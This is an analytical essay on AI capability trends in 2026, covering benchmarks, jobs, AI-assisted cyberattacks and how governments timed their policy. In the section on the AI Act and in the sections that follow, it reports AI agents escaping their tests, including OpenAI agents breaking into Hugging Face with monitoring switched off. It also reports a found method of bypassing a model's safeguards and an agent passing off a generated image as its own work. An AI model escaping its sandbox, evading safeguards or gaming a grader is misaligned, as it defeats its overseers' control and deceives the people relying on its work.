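In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Researchers then test it on text they held back. If the model gave the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. The average over all tokens is the pretraining loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began solving open problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for that model.

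The measure avoids some problems with benchmarks. It has no pass mark, and companies can use it on models of very different ability. OpenAI tests its models on its own internal code, which isn't on the internet for a model to memorise.

METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This is surprising because the standard formulas relating loss to computing power predict that loss will fall more and more slowly if a company increases its computing power at a steady rate. Under those formulas, each further reduction of the same size requires multiplying computing power by a larger number than the last. OpenAI must have used much more computing power than before, found better methods, or both.

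The ratio of seven partly reflects how little OpenAI's pretraining improved in the earlier period, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Over the same period, OpenAI's score on Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 153. Most of that gain came from teaching models to reason at length, which happens after pretraining and doesn't lower the loss.

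Technical changes could also have distorted the published loss figures. With GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so the loss from GPT-4o onward would look worse than it should. That would hide some of the earlier progress and make the later improvement look more sudden. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-back text.

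Observers also can't tell from the loss why progress sped up. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-running research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to AI doing the research, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. No one can use the loss to predict which new abilities will appear, either. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but writes that he doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI noticed the link between a loss of 0.76 and mathematics afterwards, and the loss may not have been the cause, since almost everything about its models was improving at the time.

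Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because the companies use different text and divide it into tokens differently. Microsoft made one such comparison, with OpenAI's permission, by testing its MAI-2 base model on the same text with the same tokens. MAI-2 scored 0.819, close to the score of the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

The record provides a different kind of evidence from benchmark scores. OpenAI's loss and METR's estimate for Anthropic could each be misleading, but the reasons would have to be different, so together they make a trend break in 2026 a good deal more likely than either does alone.

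### Evidence that would settle disputes sooner

In April, Anthropic could have settled the argument over how well Mythos Preview finds flaws by giving Opus 4.6 the same software, instructions and budget, then publishing how many confirmed flaws and false alarms each model produced. Instead, the partners got the new model and a great deal of free usage at the same time, so outsiders still can't tell how much each contributed to the results.

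Companies could also write down, before testing a new model, what it should score if the old trend continues. Observers would then know how surprising the result was, and could more easily catch a company that publicised only the best of its twenty benchmark results. This would cost almost nothing, but longer tests are more expensive. The AI Security Institute needs tasks that take experts days, some with active defenders, and has to pay people to attempt them to find out how long they take. METR (2026) reports a similar shortage in AI research, where most of the good benchmarks have no human score, or only one from people who had 8 or 40 hours.

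Unreleased models pose the hardest problem because they may show a break in the trend months before public models do. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic, Google and other developers to publish their loss figures as OpenAI has, even if nobody can compare them at first. He thinks securities law may prevent Anthropic from doing so until December 14, when the quiet period after its share sale ends. Microsoft has suggested measuring loss per byte of text instead of per token, which would make comparisons across companies fairer.

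All of this might still show only that models are better at tests. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that records of real work inside OpenAI and Google show much slower gains than forecasters had projected from benchmarks. He couldn't say much about Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable data. Its staff estimated in a survey that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but METR urges great caution with such figures. A company could get a more reliable answer by randomly choosing which projects may use the new model, limiting the rest to the old one, and comparing what each group finishes.

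## How quickly a new capability changes work and security

A real jump in capability can change some things within weeks and leave others unchanged for years. In October 2025 the best AI agent on a test of freelance work failed 39 projects out of 40, and few clients would hire a freelancer with that record. The same success rate could be enough for a burglar, because someone who tries 200 doors, with a 1 in 40 chance of opening each, has a 99% chance of getting into at least one house.

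The harms of a new AI capability tend to arrive sooner than its benefits. A harmful use may need only one motivated person, who loses little by failing and can try again. A beneficial use often requires a firm to reorganise its work, and the firm can lose a customer if something goes wrong. But a programmer can benefit from an AI coding assistant without waiting for a firm to reorganise, and a government that wanted to watch its whole population with AI would need a large organisation.

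### Adaptation time

Adaptation time, the defenders' head start, matters mainly for the harms. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls it an "adaptation buffer" and explains that it runs out because matching last year's best model gets cheaper, even as training the best model costs more every year. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government that wants to keep one dangerous ability away from terrorists therefore has to watch more people each year. Toner compares this to a world in which bomb-makers need less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of soil is a suspect.

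Falling prices can shorten adaptation time even if the models stay the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one target in 1,000 yields an attacker $20,000, so each target is worth $20 on average. If running an AI agent costs $100 per target, the attacker loses money. At $5, the attacker earns $15 per target and has a reason to try everyone. Real prices vary far more. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports costs from about $0.04 per task for DeepSeek V4 Flash to over $31 for Anthropic's Fable 5. The cheaper model is weaker, but guessing passwords doesn't require the best one.

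Open-weight copies have a more abrupt effect. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and its users can remove the safeguards. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June.

Toner sees two ways to gain time. Developers can delay wide release somewhat, and testers can forecast a dangerous ability earlier, so that defenders start preparing before anyone has it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly calls for more work on adapting society, alongside efforts to change what AI systems can do. But defenders can lose that time if someone finds a technique that makes models already released much better at hacking. Toner is also less hopeful that adaptation will help against AI systems that escape control. The Hugging Face break-in supports that doubt, since it gave outsiders no time to prepare.

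### The Remote Labor Index

AI agents failed 39 out of 40 projects on the *Remote Labor Index*. To build the test, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 550 finished projects, mostly by paying freelancers for samples of past work, and kept 240. Each comes with the client's brief, any files the client supplied and the work the professional delivered. In one project, the agent gets a voice recording and has to make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

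Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Manus, the best agent in October 2025, reached 2.5%, or six projects. More than a third of the agents' submissions were incomplete, including a video that ran for 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes.

By July 2026, Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, or about 99 projects. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, so about 60% of the year's gain came between two successive versions of one model. It is debatable how surprising the November score was, because a straight line through the October and July scores gives about 22% for November, while a constant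 rate of growth gives about 36%.

Some of the earlier gain came from more generous testing. Scale AI's public results table, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists a limit of $30 per project for the original agents. In July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second agent criticised each piece of work before submission. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950, compared with the professionals' average charge of $633. At a success rate of 41.3%, the same spending would come to about $360 per accepted project.

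Someone still has to separate the good work from the bad. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that passed 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a render of its own crude 3D model. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model, and AI judges are still bad at using the kind of software needed to do that.

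A firm also can't assume that agents will take over the short jobs first. On this index, agents are no less likely to succeed at jobs that take people longer. They took minutes to finish some coding and digital art jobs that would take a person hours, but couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

The index leaves out work that involves a team or conversations with the client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Even a perfect score wouldn't mean AI could do a whole job.

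Models do much worse when they have to work out for themselves what matters. On a test built from thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts, Fable 5 met every requirement in only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's article. In November the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, which puts models in simulated workplaces for up to eight hours. The best model completed 12% of the work, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. Epoch AI tried Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own staff's tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

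### Doing a task once and doing it every time

An agent that can do a task may still fail when given the same task again. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) for 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, one of customer service and one of general assistant work. They ran each task five times, then reworded the instructions and broke some of the tools.

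One measure of consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because its user knows what to expect. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36.

Over 24 months, overall reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely at all in general assistant work. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Newer models were better at estimating how often they would be right overall, but in the general tasks they weren't noticeably better at telling which of their answers were wrong. A firm needs that ability to send only the doubtful cases to a person.

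Narayanan and Kapoor worked on this study, and its result suits their theory that AI will spread slowly. But researchers at Google, which sells AI, found a similar gap in newer models. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on one try. Those five averaged 86% when an answer counted only if the model was right every time, including on close variants of the question.

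Small failure rates add up when nobody checks the work. If an agent completes 90% of tasks and its failures are independent, it has a 12% chance of completing 20 in a row. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that such an agent may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own. They think programmers adopted AI coding assistants so quickly because a person reviews the code before it takes effect.

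Checking AI work also takes time. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reports that in a survey of 1,150 American workers, 40% said they had received "workslop", or low-quality AI-generated work, in the previous month. Some errors are also hard to spot. When Microsoft researchers gave long assignments to leading models from early 2026, the models corrupted an average of 25% of document content, according to Futurism's *Microsoft AI Researchers Just Discovered Something*.

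### What has happened to jobs

In the boldest forecasts, AI agents overtake people in almost all jobs during 2026 and 2027. Researchers at Berkeley built a benchmark to test that prediction, and agents completed about a quarter of the tasks (PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave no date, but told Jones that people working with AI would do best at first and that using AI alone would eventually be more efficient, as happened in chess. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's capabilities to take a long time to have any large effect on employment.

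Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Its effect on jobs is much less clear.

Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread job losses. In October the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people since late 2022 had fallen more in exposed occupations, but it also found no discernible fall in total headcount. Head Topics reported in November that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

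Together, the American and French results suggest that firms respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners and keeping the staff they have, which is consistent with slow diffusion. The Canadian result is a reason for caution, because a weak economy also hits young people first. The timing is also hard to explain, because the French comparison starts in late 2022, when no AI agent could have finished a freelance project. Either firms needed fewer beginners once their senior staff had chatbots, or something other than AI caused part of the fall.

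Employers' own explanations for layoffs are less informative. American companies blamed AI for more than 100,000 job cuts in the first half of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. That is a small share of the total, because American employers dismiss more than a million people in an ordinary month. Managers may also blame AI to avoid admitting that sales are poor.

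The evidence on jobs so far fits the slow view better, but none of these studies can measure the effect of models released in the autumn. If the fast view is right, the gap for young workers should widen in 2027 and begin to appear among older workers, in countries with strong economies as well as weak ones. Another useful measure would be the share of AI-generated work that firms use without anyone checking it. If that share stays small while automation rates rise, poor reliability is probably holding firms back.

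### The attacks since September 2026

The harms came faster. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The attackers used programs designed for penetration testing, in which companies try to break into their own systems to find weak points. These programs look for machines exposed to the internet, then rapidly try lists of weak passwords. The attackers run them with cheap open models or with access from illicit resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*.

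None of this was technically new. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* adds that the attackers relied on careless set-ups that organisations had left in place for years, rather than on known but unpatched flaws. AI tools can now find these set-ups in minutes. According to CyberScoop, the NCSC said that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

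The rise followed a year in which serious attacks on Britain may have become rarer. The NCSC counted 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, and 204 the year before, according to CPO Magazine's *UK NCSC Annual Report*. If the centre counted both years the same way, the first five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview fell within a fairly quiet year.

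Japan has more detailed figures. Companies there must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them. *Double Trouble*, an article on Nippon.com, reports that the commission received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June, then 830 in the first 16 days of October. Sada El-Balad's *تصاعد في الهجمات السيبرانية يطال بيانات شخصية لنحو 260 مليون شخص* gives a total of 303 for September, so the daily rate rose about fivefold between September and early October.

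The number of attacks probably rose by less than that, because one attack on a shared supplier can produce hundreds of reports. On October 7 a Japanese cloud provider, IDC Frontier, said ransomware had cut off services for 495 corporate and municipal clients (The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed*). If many of them filed their own reports, that attack alone would account for a good part of October's total. A private institute found a smaller but still large increase, counting 193 reported incidents in Japan in October, about 2.4 times September's number (TRT Haber's *Financial Times* summary).

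### Whether Mythos Preview started it

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. The British rise began about five months later, and Japan's sharpest increase about six months later. Both came before Anthropic had expected many other companies to have comparable models.

The way the attackers got in is the best reason to doubt that Mythos Preview, or the models that followed it, caused the attacks. Mythos Preview's strength was exploiting software flaws, but the attackers in Britain were guessing passwords, which far weaker models can do.

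By September, there were also free penetration-testing tools that run without human direction, including Artex and Cairn, which appeared in 2026. These tools might have produced a similar wave even if Anthropic had never built the model.

Japan's figures also rose in a way that a new model can't easily explain. According to an analyst cited by TRT Haber, Japan had about half as many reported attacks per person as the United States from January to September, then 43% more than the United States in October. Attackers can use the same models against either country, so something particular to Japan must have contributed, perhaps its companies' reliance on shared suppliers, or gangs that noticed how well the first attacks had worked.

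None of this rules out the use of the most capable models in attacks. Illicit resellers can offer access to commercial models as well as open ones, and the experts who spoke to The Straits Times thought that recent attacks appeared to involve advanced AI. The repairs that Anthropic's partners made over the summer may also have prevented attacks, though nobody can count how many.

### Old weaknesses and slow defences

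The NCSC had forecast much of this. In May 2025 it judged that AI tools were highly likely to give more states and criminals the ability to break into systems by 2027. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reported that the NCSC expected more intrusions through better versions of existing techniques, with few new kinds of attack.

People who expect AI to change society slowly can point out that ordinary precautions, namely strong passwords and few machines open to the internet, would have prevented most of these attacks without any restriction on AI. Those who fear rapid harm can reply that organisations have had decades to take these precautions and many still hadn't when the attacks came, while the attackers needed only months to take up the new tools. Both are right, but the second point matters more for planning, because time to adapt protects only the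 organisations that use it.

Better records could show how much of the rise is due to AI. Regulators would have to date each incident by when the break-in happened, count an attack on a shared supplier once, and record how the attacker got in. The most worrying change would be a growing share of break-ins at organisations that follow good practice, because that would mean attackers were no longer limited to old weaknesses.

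Testers could also measure adaptation time directly. The AI Security Institute could run every important open-weight model through The Last Ones, the simulated attack that Mythos Preview was the first to finish, and publish the cost of each success. Defenders would then know how many months they had between the first model that could finish the attack and the first such model that anyone could download.

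## Whether acting early costs more than acting late

Governments have to decide how to use adaptation time while they still know little about the danger. The technology policy scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. People can easily change a young technology but can't yet foresee why they will need to. By the time they see its effects, they depend on it, and change has become "expensive, difficult, and time-consuming".

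A government that waits to act loses much more control over open-weight models than over models that companies host themselves, because nobody can recall open-weight models once they are released.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a danger is real with probability p and would cause society a loss of 100 if nobody acted. A government can act now, which costs 10 and removes 80% of the loss. Or it can wait a year, learn whether the danger is real, and spend nothing if it isn't. But acting late also costs 10 and removes only 40% of the loss.

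Let p be the probability that the danger is real. If the government acts now, it pays 10 in either case and loses another 20 if the danger is real, so the expected cost is 10 + 20p. If it waits, it pays nothing if the alarm is false and 10 + 60 = 70 if the danger is real, so the expected cost is 70p. The two expected costs are equal when p is 20%, and acting now has the lower expected cost when p is higher.

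The government could also spend 1 now on preparation, such as hiring experts and creating a legal power that stays unused until needed, so that late action would remove 70% of the loss. The expected cost is then 1 + 40p, the lowest of the three options when p is between about 3% and 45%.

| Chance that the danger is real | Act now | Wait | Prepare, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
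| 10% | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 20% | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| 40% | 18 | 28 | 17 |
| 60% | 22 | 42 | 25 |

Preparation does well in this example because it is assumed to be cheap and very effective. If preparation raised the effect of late action only from 40% to 45%, it would never be the best choice. Waiting would be cheapest when p is below 20%, and acting now would be cheapest when p is above 20%.

### The numbers people dispute

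Sceptics mainly dispute p. Someone who puts it at 1% has no reason even to prepare. But people who agree about p can still disagree about what to do, because they choose different values for the other numbers in the example.

| Change to the example | Acting now beats waiting when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Late action removes 75% of the loss | 67% |
| After a false alarm, a bad rule costs another 40 before anyone repeals it | 56% |
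| Action costs 30, early or late | 43% |
| Late action costs 20, early action still costs 10 | 17% |
| The loss is 10,000 | 0.25% |

If AI changes society as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a government has time to correct its mistakes, and late action might remove 75% of the loss. Accelerationists think action costs far more than 10 because it delays cures and economic growth. Jack Clark warns that states rarely give back powers, which is a reason to also count the harm from a bad rule that outlives its purpose. A legislature can reduce that harm by giving the rule an expiry date.

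People who fear a catastrophe put the loss far above 100. If it is 10,000, preparing is the best choice only up to a probability of about 0.9%, and above that the government should act at once. This may be why Dario Amodei thinks preparation is no longer enough. But nobody can reliably tell a 0.1% chance of an unprecedented disaster from a 1% chance, so when the stakes are this high, the right choice depends almost entirely on a guess about the probability.

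The example also assumes that the government will learn the truth by waiting a year, which is optimistic. Seven months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, analysts still disagreed about how large a jump it was. If the government learns nothing by waiting, it faces the same choice a year later with a weaker remedy, so it should act now if p is above 12.5% and otherwise not act at all. Waiting makes sense only if someone uses the time to learn more, which also costs money.

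### Early rules that missed

In the late 1980s, record companies worried about digital audio tape, which let people make perfect copies of a CD and then perfect copies of those copies. Congress responded with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. The Act required digital recorders to include a system that blocked copies of copies, and manufacturers had to pay a royalty on each recorder and on blank tapes and discs.

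Few consumers bought digital tape recorders. People copied music on computers instead, and the act's definitions largely left computers out. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the act didn't cover the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, because it copied files from a computer's hard drive. The file-sharing service Napster started the same year. Congress had foreseen the danger to record companies seven years early, but it wrote the law for digital tape recorders. The law was fairly cheap, but it prevented almost none of the loss, which is a reason to doubt the 80% in the example.

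The European Union's AI Act is a larger but less clear case. The European Commission proposed it in early 2021, about 18 months before ChatGPT appeared, with uses such as facial recognition in mind. Legislators were still negotiating when chatbots became popular, so they could add rules for general-purpose models before passing the law in 2024. If they had quickly adopted the first draft, the law would have hardly mentioned the models that now cause most concern.

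Even the revised law soon became dated. Valérie Hayer, a member of the European Parliament, said that when it passed, "we couldn't even conceive of what AI is now able to do", according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express republished.

Then the EU postponed some of the act's most detailed duties, which cover high-risk uses of AI in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The Commission had proposed changes in November 2025, partly to give businesses more time. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the final amendment to July 27, six days before the deadline. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review. That is more than six and a half years after the act was first proposed.

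Europe passed the AI Act early but put off much of the preparation needed to make it work. Gabriele Mazzini, who helped lead the drafting and left the Commission in 2024, complained that officials wanted to "pass the law and think about implementation later". The Commission appointed the act's 60-member scientific panel only in June 2026, and its AI safety unit has about 40 people.

### Whether the AI Act covers a test that goes wrong

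The act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so it is unclear whether the act applied. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute the act's reach. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said in October that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing. The official said the rules do take effect if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face.

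That rule is sensible, but it applies only after an escape. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the Commission's thinking said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If a court accepted that, the Commission could fault a company's precautions before anything escaped.

The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October, almost three months after OpenAI's disclosure. It was planning to open formal proceedings in December or January, about five months after the disclosure. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. The process is slow, but the Commission could at least start from an existing law. The act's general powers to ask questions and investigate have helped much more here than its attempt to forecast AI's uses in detail.

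### Late action against covid-19

The British government ordered a national lockdown on March 23, 2020. Infections had been doubling about every three or four days, so a week's delay let them grow roughly fourfold. The official Covid-19 Inquiry reported in November 2025 that, according to modelling, locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, nearly half the total.

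The inquiry also concluded that if the government had introduced milder measures sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. Late action therefore imposed a greater burden and achieved less. The original example instead assumes that early and late action are equally burdensome.

Britain had prepared for an influenza pandemic. Its 2011 strategy assumed that the government could do little to stop a new flu virus from spreading, so it concentrated on treating the sick and coping with the deaths. The country stockpiled antiviral drugs that work against flu but not against a coronavirus, and it had no comparable plans for mass testing or large-scale contact tracing. Britain got much less from its spending than it expected because so much of the preparation depended on one scenario.

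These cases can't show how often early action is worthwhile, because people remember disasters that earlier action would have reduced and forget false alarms. Covid-19 also spread at a rate that epidemiologists could measure within weeks. AI has no equivalent of a daily case count, so a government would find it harder to know when it needs to act.

### The American response, day by day

The American record in 2026 can be measured in days. A reasonable starting point is April 7, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and, according to Steidler's *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal* (2026), brought it to the Trump administration's attention.

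| Date | Step | Days since April 7 |
|---|---|---|
| May 21 | President Trump postpones an executive order on AI and cybersecurity | 44 |
| June 2 | Trump signs the order | 56 |
| June 4 | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan publish a draft bill | 58 |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 66 |
| July 23 | Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act | 107 |
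| August 4 | The White House shows companies its draft for voluntary reviews | 119 |
| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House Accord | 175 |
| December 3 | The White House and the companies set dates for the Accord | 240 |
| December 31 | Deadline for internal safety teams and outside auditors | 268 |
| January 31, 2027 | Deadline for minimum internal controls | 299 |

Only the June 12 order compelled a company to do anything.

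Fifty-six days is quick for a government, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was nearly as good at hacking as the first version of Mythos Preview, two weeks after Anthropic's announcement. To review GPT-5.5 under a new process, the government would have needed to have that process in place before Mythos Preview existed.

### Congress after Mythos

Lori Trahan told The New York Times that her jaw dropped when she read Anthropic's warning. During votes that day, she crossed the House floor to speak to Jay Obernolte, who has a master's degree in AI. Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Obernolte had already spent months looking for a Democrat to support an AI bill that would override state laws.

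They had a draft within two months and a formal bill seven weeks later. Then progress stopped. Some members wanted to wait until after the November elections, others didn't want to restrain an industry that Trump wanted to leave alone, and companies lobbied hard. On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a revised bill, but ten days later she still hadn't released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill will expire if it hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

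Faster drafting would have made little difference. The bill took 107 days to draft, and no committee has voted on it in the 135 days since.

### The executive order and the Fable 5 episode

Trump postponed his order on May 21, the day he had planned to sign it, saying he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The administration had reportedly considered compulsory reviews and dropped the idea. In earlier drafts, it asked companies to give the government access to a model 90 days ahead, but in the signed order it asked for no more than 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

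The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified way of measuring models' hacking skills (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then offer those models for review. The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing.

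Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company switched the models off for everyone because it couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Fable 5 et Mythos 5 suspendus* (2026).

Bullock argues that the government seemed to be "caught by surprise" and improvised with powers that Congress had never designed for AI. That is fair, but before the launch, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and other testers had spent thousands of hours trying to get past the models' safeguards. They found no method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. Another company then reported a narrower method, which involved asking Mythos 5 to analyse some code and repair its flaws. Anthropic said it had received only spoken evidence of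 the problem.

The government had early access but no procedure for deciding how serious a newly reported weakness was or what response it justified. The controls ended after 18 days, once Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. A prepared agency might have asked for the same safeguards without shutting off the models, or agreed with Anthropic that the flaw was too narrow to matter.

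### The voluntary reviews

The review framework was due on August 1. On August 4, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies went to Washington to discuss a draft. Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. The companies accepted the arrangement, but outsiders still didn't know the thresholds or which "trusted partners" would get early access, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocates asked Trump on September 9 to release the framework.

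There is a case for keeping the hacking tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do well on them. It is harder to see why the public can't know how many models the government has reviewed.

The order was partly a second attempt at work the government had started early, in 2023, and then stopped. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Trump revoked on January 20, 2025. The new order came more than 16 months after the revocation.

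It was also short of people with AI expertise. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, wrote in June, "Nobody I know in the Trump administration has any frontier AI experience", according to Mother Jones. He has since joined OpenAI, which gives him an interest in how the government treats AI companies, but the shortage fits Bullock's argument that a government can't build this kind of expertise in days or even months.

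### The White House Accord

On September 29, 70 days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Trump and six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of checks. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team confirms that the monitoring works, an outside auditor tests the controls, and a committee of the board oversees all of it. The accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

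The accord also lacked dates at first. On October 4 Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a task force (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Two months later the task force and the companies agreed on the deadlines (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The auditors' deadline comes about four weeks after the start of the period when Anthropic expected many rivals to match Mythos Preview.

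### What earlier action could have changed

The accord's second layer is the most relevant to the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had left its monitoring off during those tests. An internal team that had to confirm the monitoring was running would have had a good chance of noticing that it was off. If the same two-page text had been in force by June, it might have prevented the break-in.

But officials would probably have written something different in April. Mythos Preview had made them worry about what outsiders could do with a released model, and the June order deals mainly with that. The accord's language about models that get into other systems came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. This is the Collingridge dilemma on a scale of months, since a detailed rule written in April would probably have missed the problem that became public in July.

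A general power would have stayed useful longer. An agency with a few experts and the right to ask what happened could have learned in late May that an OpenAI agent had accessed the internet without permission, even if the agency hadn't predicted anything. This is the best argument in the American record for preparing early, though it depends on OpenAI reporting a small incident honestly and on somebody in the agency seeing why it mattered.

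Earlier reviews of frontier models would have done little against the autumn's cyberattacks if most attackers were guessing passwords with cheap models. The order's lesser-known sections were more likely to help. They gave agencies 30 days to strengthen government systems and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defences. A government could have taken these steps in April, or in 2024, even if it doubted every claim about Mythos Preview.

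### How to find out

Warnings look more obvious in hindsight. To test fairly whether an earlier auditor would have helped in the late-May incident, OpenAI could give that month's incident reports, including the many that came to nothing, to outside evaluators who don't know the story, and leave out what happened later. If the evaluators picked out the unauthorised internet access as urgent, an earlier auditor would probably have helped. If they ranked it well below other reports, the auditor might have missed it too.

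The White House could publish how many models it has examined in the voluntary reviews, how long each review took, and how many flaws led a company to change something before release. If the reviews mostly find what the companies already knew, waiting until August to start them did little harm. Researchers could assess the help to hospitals and utilities by comparing break-ins at organisations that received it in the summer with break-ins at similar organisations that were still waiting.

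Nobody knows how well late action would work in an emergency, either. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at Harvard, told Mother Jones that there was no public sign of AI companies running anything like fire drills for shutting down their models. A few drills would give a better-grounded estimate than the 40% invented for the example.

Economists could also measure the cost of acting early. A government order left Anthropic's customers without Fable 5 for 18 days, and economists could ask them what work they put off, paid more for or did worse. The result would understate the cost of a rule that covered every company, because in June those customers could switch to another company's model.

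## Whether restraint can survive competition

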